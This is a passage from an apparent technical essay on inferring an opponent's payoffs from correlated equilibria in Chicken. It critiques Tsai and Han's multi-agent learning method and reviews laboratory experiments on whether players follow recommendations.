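| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) | y ≥ x ≥ y/3 | about 27° |
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), a fully mixed Nash equilibrium | x = y | two opposite directions |

In a pure equilibrium, each player always takes the same action. If player 1 always gives way and player 2 always dares, the agent learns that x is not negative but nothing about y, because player 2 never faces a driver who dares.

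The coin toss covers both situations but still reveals only the signs of player 2's payoff gaps. Player 2 knows from each recommendation what player 1 is about to do, so never has to weigh one gap against the other. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) uses a definition of equivalence that suits such cases. Two payoff functions are equivalent if they rank the player's own actions in the same order for every combination of the others' actions. Player 2's payoffs are equivalent to those of the traffic-light driver for whom a crash is worth −99, because both dare when the other driver is certain to give way and give way when the other is certain to dare.

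P reveals more because it leaves player 2 in doubt on hearing C, and player 2 must then weigh one gap against the other.

#### Fully mixed equilibria

In a fully mixed Nash equilibrium, both players choose independently and use all their actions. Let q be the probability that player 1 gives way. If player 2 dares instead of giving way, it gains x with probability q and loses y with probability 1 − q. A player that does both must be indifferent, so qx = (1 − q)y. If the gaps are not zero, it follows that

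x/y = (1 − q)/q.

If player 1 gave way three quarters of the time, the ratio would be 1/3. The formula doesn't include how often player 2 dares, so once the agent knows that player 2 mixes, everything else it learns about player 2's payoffs comes from how often player 1 gives way.

The equation does not determine whether x and y are positive or negative. Reversing both signs turns the true payoffs into, for example, (6, 5, 0, 1)/12, which describe a driver who likes to copy player 1 but is also indifferent when player 1 gives way half the time. The same problem arises in matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time, so an observer who saw only those frequencies could not tell which player wanted a match. A mediator couldn't help the observer, because the even mixture is also the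 game's only correlated equilibrium.

Obedience to P reveals the sign, because the copying driver would disobey on hearing D. So an agent that saw player 2 obey P on some days and mix evenly with player 1 on others would know both the ratio and the sign, assuming only that player 2 is not indifferent in every situation.

The exact equation depends on player 2 using both actions. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* shows how abruptly the inference changes, with an example that carries over to Chicken. If player 1 always gives way and player 2 always dares, the agent learns that b ≥ a. If player 2 gives way even once in a million rounds as part of an exact equilibrium, the agent must conclude that b = a. In general, actions that a player never uses provide only inequalities.

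### Counting the unknowns

Chicken is unusually favourable to the agent. If player 1 has m actions and player 2 has n, then player 2 has mn payoffs. For each of player 1's actions, the agent can compare one of player 2's actions with each of the n − 1 others, so there are m(n − 1) independent gaps. The other m numbers are the amounts w(i).

A fully mixed Nash equilibrium makes all n of player 2's actions equally good, which gives n − 1 equations. That leaves (m − 1)(n − 1) numbers undetermined, one of which is the scale. A single fully mixed equilibrium therefore fixes the ratio between the gaps in a two-by-two game, where only the scale is undetermined, but not in any larger game.

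| Actions for each player | Payoffs of player 2 | Gaps | Equations | Left undetermined, including the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 81 |

Rock-paper-scissors is a three-by-three example. Suppose both players choose each action a third of the time. With ordinary stakes, player 2 gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so each action earns it 0 on average. Each action also earns 0 on average if wins and losses with rock count ten times as much for player 2, or if player 2 instead gets 2 for matching player 1's action and −1 otherwise.

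These players can behave differently when player 1 departs from the even mixture. Suppose player 1 plays rock 50% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 30%. With ordinary stakes, player 2 expects 0.2 from paper and 0.1 from rock, so it plays paper. If its payoffs from playing rock are ten times as large, it expects 1 from rock and plays that instead. The player who likes to match also plays rock, because that is player 1's most likely move.

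*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) describes the same difficulty for firms deciding whether to enter a market. An observed decision reflects the firm's payoff averaged over what the rival might do. A payoff that is high when the rival enters and low when it stays out can therefore look the same as one that doesn't depend on the rival.

#### What would make the gaps unique

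To determine all the gaps up to a common scale, the agent needs m(n − 1) − 1 independent equations, plus one strict preference to give the sign. Each equation must come from a situation where player 2 is indifferent between two of its actions. In Chicken, one such situation is enough.

In rock-paper-scissors, the agent needs five equations, and the even mixture gives two. The other three could come from mixtures at which two of player 2's actions tie for best. With ordinary stakes, rock and paper tie when player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). Paper and scissors tie at (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), and scissors and rock tie at (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). An agent that knew about all these ties could infer that every win was worth the same to player 2, after allowing for the amounts w(i). A single equilibrium cannot give all five equations, so the agent would have to see player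 2 respond to several patterns of play while player 2's payoffs stayed the same.

Inequalities can also narrow down the gaps, but a finite number of strict inequalities never makes them unique. If player 2 strictly prefers to obey every recommendation, it will still do so after any small enough change in its payoffs, so a range of gaps always fits.

#### Why the true numbers would still be missing

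Even if the agent knew every gap, it would not know w(i), because w(i) cancels whenever player 2 compares its own actions. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an outsider pays players for their actions and learns how large the gaps are in units of money, but still recovers each player's payoffs only up to a term that depends on the others' actions.

To learn about w(i), the agent needs to see player 2 make a choice that affects what player 1 does. Player 2 would show that it cares about player 1's action if it paid player 1 to give way, or gave way today in the hope that player 1 would return the favour tomorrow. The agent could also detect the even bet from earlier this way, since a player who had placed it would pay player 1 to dare.

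Liu and Lin's firms are in this position. A firm's decision today affects the state of the market tomorrow, and the rival's behaviour depends on that state, so the firm has a reason to consider how much the rival's presence hurts it. In the smallest case, with two states and two actions for each firm, the firm has eight payoffs. Liu and Lin show that an observer can recover them up to a single constant by watching the firm face three suitably different rival strategies under two different laws for how the market changes. The observer must also know how heavily the firm discounts the future and how its random shocks are distributed. The constant remains unknown because it raises the firm's payoff by the same amount whatever the firms do.

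## Adding one's own payoffs to the inference

Player 1 can use its own payoffs to learn about player 2's only if it assumes either a direct link between the two payoff vectors or a rule for how the mediator chooses among equilibria.

### Links between the two payoff vectors

In a zero-sum game, player 2's payoffs are player 1's with the signs reversed. An agent that knows its own payoffs and is sure the game is zero-sum therefore has nothing left to infer. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, took the position of an outsider who knows neither player's payoffs. The zero-sum assumption halves the number of unknowns for the outsider, but many payoff vectors still fit. They chose among these with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the outsider's initial beliefs. In their simulated game of soccer, the weakest priors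 led to payoffs that would give a player using them no chance of winning, and the strongest led to payoffs about as good as the true ones.

One payoff vector also describes both players if their interests are identical. In a symmetric game, the players are interchangeable, so player 2 gets at (C, D) what player 1 gets at (D, C). Under each of these assumptions, the agent can derive a complete vector for player 2 from player 1's payoffs, (5, 1, 6, 0)/12, and test it against P. As before, x is what player 2 gains by daring when player 1 gives way, y is what it gains by giving way when player 1 dares, and obedience to P requires y ≥ x ≥ 0.

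| Assumption | Player 2's payoffs (a, b, c, d) | x | y | Would player 2 obey P? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | (−5, −1, −6, 0)/12 | 4/12 | −6/12 | No |
| Identical interests | (5, 1, 6, 0)/12 | −4/12 | 6/12 | No |
| Symmetry | (5, 6, 1, 0)/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | Yes |

A player 2 with the zero-sum payoffs would always dare. One with identical interests would give way when told to dare. So an agent that had assumed either kind of payoffs would learn from P that its assumption was wrong.

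Both assumptions have looser versions, in which the players' interests are opposed, or identical, only after we add to each player's payoffs amounts that depend on the other player's action. These amounts do not affect anyone's incentives. If we add them to player 1's payoffs before copying those payoffs to player 2, one of player 2's gaps rises and the other falls by the same amount, so x + y stays the same. The sum is −2/12 if interests are opposed, which P still rules out, and 2/12 if they are identical, which P allows. If they are identical, the game is a potential game, and the agent learns from its own payoffs that x + y = 2/12. Together with P, this puts x between 0 and 1/12, and its true value is 1/12.

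If the agent assumes that the game is symmetric, it can infer all of player 2's payoffs from its own, including their unit and the amounts that no behaviour can reveal. But it would reach the same answer without ever seeing P. P treats the two drivers alike, but this is only weak evidence for symmetry because, as we will see, P can also be the best recommendation for a pair whose payoffs differ.

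### A mediator that maximises total payoff

Suppose instead that the mediator chooses the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) call this the utilitarian correlated equilibrium in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Under the drivers' true payoffs, P is the only such equilibrium. An agent that knows the mediator's rule can use it to infer payoffs from the recommended distribution.

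It first learns that x = y. Suppose y were greater than x, so that player 2 strictly preferred to obey when told C. The mediator could then recommend (C, C) and (C, D) slightly more often, by equal amounts, and (D, C) less often, or do the reverse. Player 1 would obey in either case because it only needs (C, D) to be at least as likely as (C, C), and player 2 would obey because a small enough change doesn't reverse a strict preference. The total payoff is linear in these probabilities, so one of the two changes would raise it, and P would not be the best equilibrium. Except in the coincidental case where neither change affects the total, player 2 must therefore be indifferent when told C, which means x = y, and both must be positive. The obedience inequalities alone allowed any ratio x/y from 0 to 1.

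The agent also learns from the recommendations that the mediator passed over. Always recommending (D, C) would have been an equilibrium, and player 1 would have received 6/12 instead of the 4/12 it expects under P. Since the mediator gave up 2/12 of player 1's payoff, player 2 must gain more than 2/12 from P compared with (D, C). Always recommending (C, D) would have given player 1 only 1/12, so player 2 must lose less than 3/12 from P compared with (C, D). In symbols,

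(a + b + c)/3 − c > 2/12 and b − (a + b + c)/3 < 3/12.

With x = y > 0, these two conditions are also sufficient for P to be the unique best equilibrium, because the other corners of the set of equilibria include crashes and have lower totals. It follows that x is less than 4/12 and that a − c is more than 1/12. The difference a − c is how much more player 2 gets from giving way when player 1 gives way too than when player 1 dares, so no choice between player 2's own actions could have revealed it. Under the equivalent vector (0, 1, 6, 5)/12 from the previous section, player 2 wants player 1 to dare. That vector also explains player 2's obedience, but with those payoffs a mediator who wanted the largest total would have recommended (D, C) every time.

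All of this depends on adding the two players' payoffs together. Suppose the mediator instead gives player 1's payoffs a weight of 1 and player 2's a weight of k. Under the true payoffs, player 2 gains 3/12 from P compared with (D, C), and loses 2/12 compared with (C, D). P is therefore the best equilibrium only if 3k > 2 and 2k < 3, so k must lie between 2/3 and 3/2. If k were 2, the mediator would let player 2 dare every time. An agent that infers payoffs from the mediator's choice must therefore also know the weights, which it can't recover from the players' obedience. If it assumes equal weights when the true weight is k, it will recover player 2's payoffs multiplied by k, even with perfect data and no other mistakes.

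Lin, Adams and Beling list five rules that a pair of players might follow, including maximising the total payoff with and without regard for each player's temptation to disobey. They point out that an observer has to know which rule applies, because the players' actions do not reveal it. In Chicken, the choice of rule changes which payoffs can be inferred. If the players had bound themselves to maximise their total payoff, so that temptation no longer mattered, they would mix among the first three joint actions only if all three gave the same total. With d = 0 and payoffs summing to one, player 2's vector would have to be (3, 7, 2, 0)/12. The utilitarian correlated equilibrium rules out this vector for the same P and the same payoffs for player 1, because a player 2 with these payoffs would disobey when told C.

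#### Why the assumption is hard to impose

In larger games, the agent can't add the mediator's aim to its list of linear constraints. To check that P has the largest total, it would have to compare P with every other equilibrium, and which distributions are equilibria depends on the payoffs it is trying to find. Lin, Adams and Beling say that nobody knows linear conditions on the payoffs that would guarantee a unique equilibrium of this type. Instead, they use a linear program to search the payoffs that satisfy the obedience inequalities for ones that make the total under the observed distribution large and as close as possible to the largest total available if nobody had to be persuaded to obey. The program also favours payoff vectors with many zeros.

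They tested the program on two small grid worlds in which two agents walk home and each receives 1 on arrival. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the program's error score was 0.0013 in one world and practically zero in the other. A method that assumed a Nash equilibrium and treated the players separately scored 0.089 and 0.083. The preference for zeros suited these worlds, where almost everything except getting home had a payoff of zero.

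The substitute does less well in Chicken. If player 1's payoffs are known, and player 2's are non-negative and sum to one, the preference for zeros has no effect and the program returns (7, 12, 5, 0)/24 for player 2. With this vector, the largest total at any joint action is 17/24, just above the 16/24 that the pair expects under P. But one of the joint actions that reach 17/24 is (D, C), which is an equilibrium. So the mediator would not choose P, which contradicts the assumption behind the estimate. The program favors payoffs for which the need for obedience lowers the pair's total very little. In Chicken it lowers the total a good deal, to 8/12 from the 10/12 that the drivers could have at (C, C) if they could trust each other to give way.

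Every game has at least one utilitarian correlated equilibrium, and some have more than one, although Lin, Adams and Beling also state that every game has exactly one. In the doorway version of Chicken, where each player gets 0 if exactly one of them dares and −1/12 otherwise, the two pure equilibria and every lottery between them tie for the largest total payoff.

Without a mediator, the agent needs some other reason to think that the players have reached the best equilibrium. Learning from experience is not enough by itself. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if players switch to other actions with probabilities proportional to their regret at not having used them before, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. It need not approach the best equilibrium in that set, so players who learn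 this way could settle into always playing (C, D).

### How Tsai and Han's learners reach P

Tsai and Han combine the assumption that players reach the best equilibrium with a direct link between the players' payoffs. In the first stage they find the distribution, and in the second they infer player 2's payoffs from it.

In the first stage, each of the two neural networks holds a proposal, a set of probabilities for the four joint actions. At every step, a network can raise, lower or keep each of the first three probabilities, which gives 27 possible moves, and the fourth probability is whatever remains. Each change is 0.005, and a round lasts 200 steps so that a network has time to reach any proposal. The network takes the current and previous proposals as input and outputs a probability for each move.

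Tsai and Han score each step by averaging the two learners' proposals and giving each learner its expected payoff under that average. They give later steps more weight because those steps have more influence on where the round ends. Since the scores are always positive, using them directly would make the networks favour any move they tried. Tsai and Han therefore compare each score with the average over the 40 rounds in a training epoch, so a move becomes more likely only if it did better than average.

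The two learners started with low and unstable payoffs. At about epoch 80 they reached the mixed Nash equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 0.25 each. Player 2 then began pulling the distribution towards (C, D), the outcome with its highest payoff, and at about epoch 130 player 1 began pulling the other way. From about epoch 170 until the run ended, after more than 500 epochs, every round ended at P, with an expected payoff of 0.3333 each.

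It is not clear why they stopped there. Tsai and Han do not prove that the training leads to P, and the scores do not penalise a distribution that a player would want to disobey. Because each learner's score is an average, half of it depends only on its own proposal and half only on the other's. Player 1 would do best to propose (D, C) with certainty whatever player 2 proposed, and player 2 would do best to propose (C, D). The average of those two proposals is a coin toss between the pure equilibria, which gives each player 3.5/12, or about 0.29. Both would get more from P, but neither learner could improve on the coin toss alone. The scoring rule as described therefore favours the coin toss, so other features of the training must have contributed to the reported result.

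Other attempts suggest that this stage can fail. Sampat found that neural networks trained to minimise their own regret ignored a mediator's signals and settled on Nash strategies. They learned to follow the signals only after Sampat replaced that objective with one based directly on obedience.

Once the learners have settled down, player 1 works only from P and its own payoffs, and ignores other evidence from the first stage. The learners can see each other's proposals, and each proposal covers both players' actions. When player 2 pulls towards (C, D), it shows that it prefers (C, D) to the other joint actions. If its payoffs were the equivalent (0, 1, 6, 5)/12, it would pull towards (D, C). Player 1 could learn from such choices how much player 2 cares about player 1's action, which it can never learn from obedience. Tsai and Han argue that the proposals reveal only preferences and not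 actual payoffs, which is fair, but preferences over joint actions are already more than P contains.

### The force of tension

In the second stage, player 1 looks for the obedient vector V₂ that maximises P·V₂, player 2's expected payoff under P. The reasoning is that the players reached P by maximising their total payoff, so the true payoffs should make that total large. Player 1's own share of the total is constant, so it doesn't affect the choice of V₂.

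As shown earlier, this objective only sets d = 0. It also does not quite reverse the original assumption, which was that the learners chose P because it was better than other distributions given fixed payoffs. The new objective holds the distribution fixed and compares payoffs.

Tsai and Han therefore add constraints based on an analogy with tension in a rope. They arrange the joint actions in increasing order of player 1's payoffs: (D, D), (C, D), (C, C), (D, C). Player 1 wants to move right along this line. They assume player 2 wants to move left along the same line, but with the crash, (D, D), moved to the right end. This already assumes a ranking of the four outcomes for player 2. P is the point where the two players' pulls balance.

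The pull of a player away from a joint action is the payoff it would gain at the next one, multiplied by the probability of that next one. At (C, C), player 1 is drawn towards (D, C), where it would get 1/12 more, and player 2 is drawn towards (C, D), where it would get b − a more. The rule requires the two pulls to be equal when neither neighbour is more likely than (C, C) itself, as is the case under P:

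(1/3)(6/12 − 5/12) = (1/3)(b − a).

The solution is b − a = 1/12. The left-hand side contains only player 1's payoffs, so this is where they enter the inference. Player 1 concludes that player 2 gains exactly as much by daring as player 1 would.

One more equation is needed, because without it a could be anything from 0 to 5/12, with b = a + 1/12, c = 11/12 − 2a and d = 0. Tsai and Han also require the equality for a mixed Nash equilibrium to hold, but they do not write it out. For player 2, it is qx = (1 − q)y, where q is the probability that player 1 gives way in that equilibrium. If the agent doesn't know q, the equality has no effect, because any positive x and y satisfy it for some q. If the agent knows that q is 1/2, perhaps because it saw the learners pass through the mixed equilibrium, it can conclude that x = y. Assuming that P is the best equilibrium gives the same equation.

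The equation x = y means that a + c = b + d, and since the four payoffs sum to one, both sides are 1/2. With d = 0, this gives b = 1/2. Then b − a = 1/12 gives a = 5/12, and a + c = 1/2 gives c = 1/12. The estimate is (5, 6, 1, 0)/12, which is how Tsai and Han get an error of zero.

The success depends on equating the two players' gains from daring, which equilibrium does not require. If player 2's payoffs were in a different unit, the gains would no longer be equal. Making both payoff vectors sum to one gives them a kind of common unit, but it need not make the gains equal. They are equal here because the game is symmetric, and an agent that knew this could have inferred player 2's payoffs directly from its own.

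#### The incoming forces

As printed, a second set of tension constraints, for the pull towards each joint action, contradicts the first. Player 1's pull into (C, C) comes from (C, D), where player 1 gets 4/12 less. The formula takes player 2's pull from the same neighbour, although player 2 is supposed to be moving in the opposite direction. It therefore requires a − b = 4/12, which contradicts b − a = 1/12 and is also incompatible with player 2 obeying when told D, so no payoff vector satisfies all the constraints.

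This looks like a slip in an index. An accompanying formula explains what to do at the right-hand end of the line, where the next joint action would be the first one again, and this makes sense only if player 2's pull comes from the right. With that correction, the constraints at (C, D), (C, C) and (D, C) are

b − a = 1/12, a − c = 4/12 and c − d = 1/12.

Together with the condition that the entries sum to one, these equations already determine (5, 6, 1, 0)/12, so player 1 needs neither player 2's obedience nor the maximisation. The right-hand sides are the differences between successive values of player 1's own payoffs, which rise from 0 to 1/12, 5/12 and 6/12.

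### An opponent that the method gets wrong

Suppose player 2's payoffs are (9, 12, 3, 0)/24. They are non-negative, sum to one and rank the joint actions in the same order as before. Both of player 2's gaps are now 3/24, compared with 2/24 for player 1. With player 1's payoffs unchanged, the totals at the four joint actions are 19/24, 14/24, 15/24 and 0. The expected total under P is 16/24, which is higher than under any other correlated equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 still gives way half the time.

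If the learners again reached the best equilibrium, player 1 would have the same information as before (its own payoffs, P and q = 1/2), so the method would again return (5, 6, 1, 0)/12, which would now be wrong.

Opponents with many other payoffs would produce the same information. Given d = 0, payoffs that sum to one and the assumption that P is the unique best equilibrium, b must be 1/2 and c must be 1/2 − a. The total at (D, C) is then 1 − a, which must be less than the 2/3 available under P, so a must be greater than 1/3. Also, a must be less than 1/2, or player 2 would not gain from daring. Every value strictly between these limits fits. The true value, 5/12, is the midpoint of this interval, so an agent that chose the midpoint would also have reported an error of zero.

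The vectors in this interval differ in how much player 2 would gain if player 1 gave way. The last column of the table below shows this using a lottery between (C, D) and (D, C). It gives the probability of (C, D) that would make player 2 indifferent between the lottery and getting (C, C) for certain.

| Player 2's payoffs | x and y | a − c | Probability of (C, D) in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
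| (9, 12, 3, 0)/24 | 3/24 | 6/24 | 2/3 |
| (5, 6, 1, 0)/12 | 2/24 | 8/24 | 4/5 |
| (11, 12, 1, 0)/24 | 1/24 | 10/24 | 10/11 |

All of these players would obey the same recommendations, because x/y is always 1. Player 1's estimate is therefore good enough to predict whether player 2 will obey, whichever of them player 2 is. It may also be good enough for Tsai and Han's purpose, which is to compute an equilibrium for two opponents who have never met. If both opponents have payoffs in this interval and play Chicken with each other, P is also their best equilibrium, whatever their exact payoffs.

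The estimate can mislead player 1 in negotiations. Suppose player 2 dares and player 1 gives way three times out of four, and they reverse roles the rest of the time. Player 1 proposes a binding agreement that both will always give way. This would raise its own payoff from 2.25/12 to 5/12 and, according to its estimate, player 2's from 4.75/12 to 5/12. But if player 2's payoffs are really (9, 12, 3, 0)/24, the agreement would lower player 2's payoff from 9.75/24 to 9/24, so player 2 would turn it down.

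### Two sets of payoffs in one paper

Tsai and Han report player 2's true payoffs with a denominator of 12 in their results, but their description of the simulation lists different payoffs, (5, 6, 3, 0)/14 for player 1 and (5, 3, 6, 0)/14 for player 2. These payoffs do not describe Chicken in the order printed. The only correlated equilibrium is for both players to always take their first action, so the learners could not have reached P as an equilibrium of this game.

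Perhaps the two vectors were accidentally swapped. If player 1 has (5, 3, 6, 0)/14 and player 2 has (5, 6, 3, 0)/14, the game is a version of Chicken in which x is 1/14 and y is 3/14. A player gains three times as much by giving way to a driver who dares as by daring against one who gives way, so the mediator can recommend (C, C) three times as often as either (C, D) or (D, C). The best equilibrium is (3/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0), which gives each player an expected payoff of 4.8/14, or about 0.343. P is still an equilibrium, but it gives each player only 0.333.

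The reported payoffs suggest that Tsai and Han's simulation used the vectors over 12 and that the description of the set-up is wrong. The vectors over 12 give exactly the 0.25 reported at the mixed Nash equilibrium, whereas the swapped vectors over 14 would give 4.5/14, or about 0.321. The 0.3333 reported at the end of training doesn't distinguish between them, because any vector that sums to one and has a zero for the crash gives an expected payoff of 1/3 under P.

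The swapped vectors also provide a second test of the tension constraints, on a symmetric game with a different best equilibrium. The outgoing force at (C, C) gives the correct answer, b − a = 1/14, because (C, D) and (D, C) are equally likely and the players' gaps are equal. The incoming force at (C, D), with its index corrected, requires b − a to be at least 3/14, so again no vector satisfies both. The corrected rule worked for the vectors over 12 only because the steps between player 1's payoffs, 1, 4 and 1, read the same in both directions, whereas the steps for the vectors over 14 are 3, 2 and 1.

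Tsai later included the study in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Houston, *Link Game Theory and Machine Learning in Theories and Applications*. The Wireless Networking, Signal Processing and Security Lab's *Dissertation* web page gives its date as 2020. The dissertation's abstract describes learning about an opponent's behaviour in much the same terms as the paper and mentions no correction to the payoffs or constraints.

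## The rationality assumptions, one by one

The agent concluded that y ≥ x ≥ 0 because player 2 obeyed P. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Player 2 chooses whatever gives it the largest expected payoff.
2. Player 2 knows P and expects player 1 to obey.
3. Player 2's payoffs stay the same for as long as the agent watches.
4. Player 2 has no private information that affects its payoffs.

If any of these is false, the agent can do the algebra correctly and still be wrong about player 2.

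A single distribution can't refute the premises. Equal payoffs fit every distribution, and ruling them out doesn't help, because other payoffs always fit too if player 1 has at least two actions. To construct them, let q_j(i) be the probability that player 1 heard i when player 2 heard j, and pay player 2 like a weather forecaster whose choice of j announces the forecast q_j:

u₂(i, j) = 2q_j(i) − Σ_h q_j(h)².

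By obeying j instead of switching to k, player 2 gains Σ_i [q_j(i) − q_k(i)]² on average. This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. (If every recommendation leads to the same forecast, the formula makes all of player 2's actions equally good in every situation. But then payoffs whose gains and losses merely balance on average also fit, as in a fully mixed equilibrium.)

The feasible set can be empty only if the agent adds restrictions, for example that both gaps are positive, or that the same payoffs must explain several distributions. Suppose player 2 obeyed (3/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0) in one month and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) in the next. The first distribution requires y ≥ 3x ≥ 0 and the second requires x = y, so only a player indifferent between its actions fits both. If the agent rules out indifference, at least one premise must be false, but the agent can't tell which without evidence from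 situations where somebody already knows the payoffs.

### Do people follow recommendations?

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, set the payoffs themselves. Their subjects played Chicken. If both players gave way, each got 7 points. If only one dared, that player got 9 and the other got 3. If both dared, neither got anything. In the notation used so far, x = 2 and y = 3. The 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates, played 40 rounds against changing partners and received recommendations in half of them. The experimenters read the distribution aloud and told subjects they could ignore the recommendations. Subjects were paid a dollar a point for two randomly chosen rounds.

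Each subject saw one of four distributions. The last column of the table shows how often a subject who ignored the advice and played the mixed Nash equilibrium would have matched the advice by chance.

| Probabilities of (C, C), (C, D), (D, C), (D, D) | Equilibrium? | Advice followed | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | Yes | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | Yes | 67.2% | 50.0% |
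| (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | Yes | 54.1% | 48.3% |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | No | 59.9% | 58.0% |

The last distribution bears on the first premise. It would give each player 6.8 points if both obeyed, more than any of the other distributions, but a subject told to give way does better by daring, because the other player is giving way eight times out of nine. Subjects followed about three quarters of the recommendations to give way at first, but 53.7 per cent in the last five rounds. So people don't simply obey, although they take a while to notice that they would earn more by disobeying. An agent that saw only obedience, and assumed that obeying was each player's best choice, would have concluded that x/y was at most 1/8, when the dollar payoffs gave a ratio of 2/3.

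The results for the third distribution are harder to reconcile with the theory. It is an equilibrium, so each subject would have done best to follow the recommendations if the others had. But it gives each player only 4.8 points, compared with 5.4 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and subjects followed it little more often than chance. These subjects had the same payoffs as those who followed P, so an agent that inferred different payoffs from their refusal would have been wrong.

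The subjects' earnings suggest a better explanation. Under P, those who followed the advice more often earned more. Under the third distribution, Duffy and Feltovich found no such relationship, because so many other subjects were ignoring the advice that there was hardly any reason to follow it. Subjects in both groups could therefore have been maximising their payoffs while holding different beliefs about what the others would do.

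### What player 2 expects of player 1

Suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 obeys each recommendation with probability r. Under P, a player 2 told C still expects player 1 to give way half the time, whatever r is, so obeying still requires y ≥ x. A player 2 told D expects player 1 to give way with probability r, and obeys only if rx ≥ (1 − r)y. If r is 0.8, x/y must be at least 1/4. The agent therefore learns more from obedience despite doubt than from obedience with full trust, which gave no lower limit above zero. In the experiment, x/y was 2/3, so obeying a recommendation to dare required r to be at least 0.6. The other player had always been told to give way, and subjects followed that advice 73.2 per cent of the time, so obeying was the right choice.

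Assuming full trust is harmless here, since it only makes the agent's range too wide. With other distributions, it can exclude the true value. Suppose the mediator uses (3/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0), and player 2 has x/y = 1/2 and r = 0.8. When told C, player 2 expects player 1 to give way with probability 0.65, so disobeying would gain it x with probability 0.65 and lose it y with probability 0.35. Since x is half of y, the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, and player 2 obeys. It also obeys when told D. An agent that assumed full trust would wrongly conclude that x/y was at most 1/3.

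*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) separates doubt about the other player from other reasons for disobeying recommendations. In its version of Chicken, each player gets 39 if both give way and 3 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 48 and the other gets 9. The experimenters recommended that both give way a quarter of the time and that exactly one dare the rest of the time. Subjects disobeyed about 20 per cent of the recommendations when playing each other, but followed them when the other player was replaced with a robot that always obeyed. They also followed them when another person received the robot's earnings, so concern for the other player's income does not explain the earlier disobedience. Cason and Sharma attribute it to the players not knowing what each expected of the other.

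Their payoffs made obedience unusually fragile. A subject told to give way faced a 40 per cent chance that the other would too. With x = 9 and y = 6, daring would gain 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 and lose 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so even a subject with full trust gained nothing by obeying, and any doubt of the kind described above made daring the better choice. The running example has a tie at the same point, but there a doubt that applies equally to both recommendations does not break the tie.

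#### Knowing what the advice means

The second premise also requires player 2 to understand the messages. In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) tested this with 214 students in Hong Kong, using a simpler game. Two players each choose X or Y and get nothing unless they match. Matching on X earns one player 9 and the other 3, and matching on Y reverses these payoffs. In each of 60 rounds, some pairs saw a random announcement of "X" or "Y", some saw one of two meaningless symbols, and some saw nothing. In theory the symbols should work as well as the letters, since the players need only agree on what each symbol means.

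| How often players matched | Letters | Symbols | No announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing partners | 91.1% | 58.0% | 54.8% |
| Fixed partners | 85.7% | 91.5% | 86.9% |

With changing partners, the symbols helped very little over the whole session. With fixed partners, the announcements made no significant difference, because many pairs took turns instead. *Learning to Coordinate* (Lee-Penagos, 2016) reports something similar for simulated agents that learn by simple adaptation. They often coordinated in complex ways, but rarely by using the shared signal.

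Two players who take turns between X and Y produce the same frequencies as two players who follow a fair random announcement, so the agent cannot infer that players are obeying the announcement just because the log matches the recommended distribution.

Players who meet repeatedly may also accept a loss now to do better later, which violates the first premise as the obedience inequalities use it. Suppose the two drivers always give way because each expects the other to retaliate after a dare. An agent that treated every round as a separate game would infer x ≤ 0, meaning that player 2 has nothing to gain by daring, although the true x is 1/12. The agent can avoid this error by using encounters between strangers, or by writing inequalities for whole plans of play, which is harder.

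#### Testing whether the others obey

To compare a log of play with the recommended distribution, Hines and Larson use Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

Σ_a (X(a) − E(a))² / E(a),

where X(a) is the number of times the players chose joint action a, and E(a) is the number that the recommended distribution predicts. (The formula in their paper leaves out one joint action, but Pearson's test includes them all.) In their example of an obedient pair, the predicted counts over 2,100 rounds are about 117, 583, 233 and 1,167, and the actual counts are 96, 601, 224 and 1,179. The statistic is about 4.7. The threshold of 6.25 means that an obedient pair fails the test one time in ten, and this pair passes. For their disobedient pair, described earlier, the formula gives 5,145 instead of the printed 5,953, but the verdict is the same.

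In Chicken, the agent would detect some kinds of disobedience much sooner than others. If player 2 dares one time in ten when told to give way, the drivers crash about once in 30 rounds. A crash has probability zero under P, so a single one proves that somebody has disobeyed, and the chance of at least one in 100 rounds is about 97 per cent. If player 2 instead gives way one time in ten when told to dare, the only sign is that (C, C) becomes slightly more common than (C, D), and the agent would need about 1,600 rounds for a 90 per cent chance of noticing.

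An agent that kept repeating the same test would keep making mistakes, so Hines and Larson make each test longer and stricter than the one before. If the probability of error in the jth test is 1/2^j, the probabilities add up to one, so an agent that tests forever will almost surely make only finitely many mistakes. Between tests, the players follow the mediator if it passed the latest test and their own learning rules if it failed.

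Duffy and Feltovich's subjects would have failed this test at once, because those who received recommendations from P crashed in 14 per cent of rounds. Their play can still be useful evidence about their payoffs.

### Low regret in place of equilibrium

The agent can ignore the recommendations and work with the distribution that the players produced. This distribution is a correlated equilibrium exactly when neither player could have gained by following a rule such as "whenever I gave way, dare instead". This condition compares what player 2 earned with what it could have earned, so it doesn't depend on player 2's beliefs. The agent can also relax the condition by allowing some regret.

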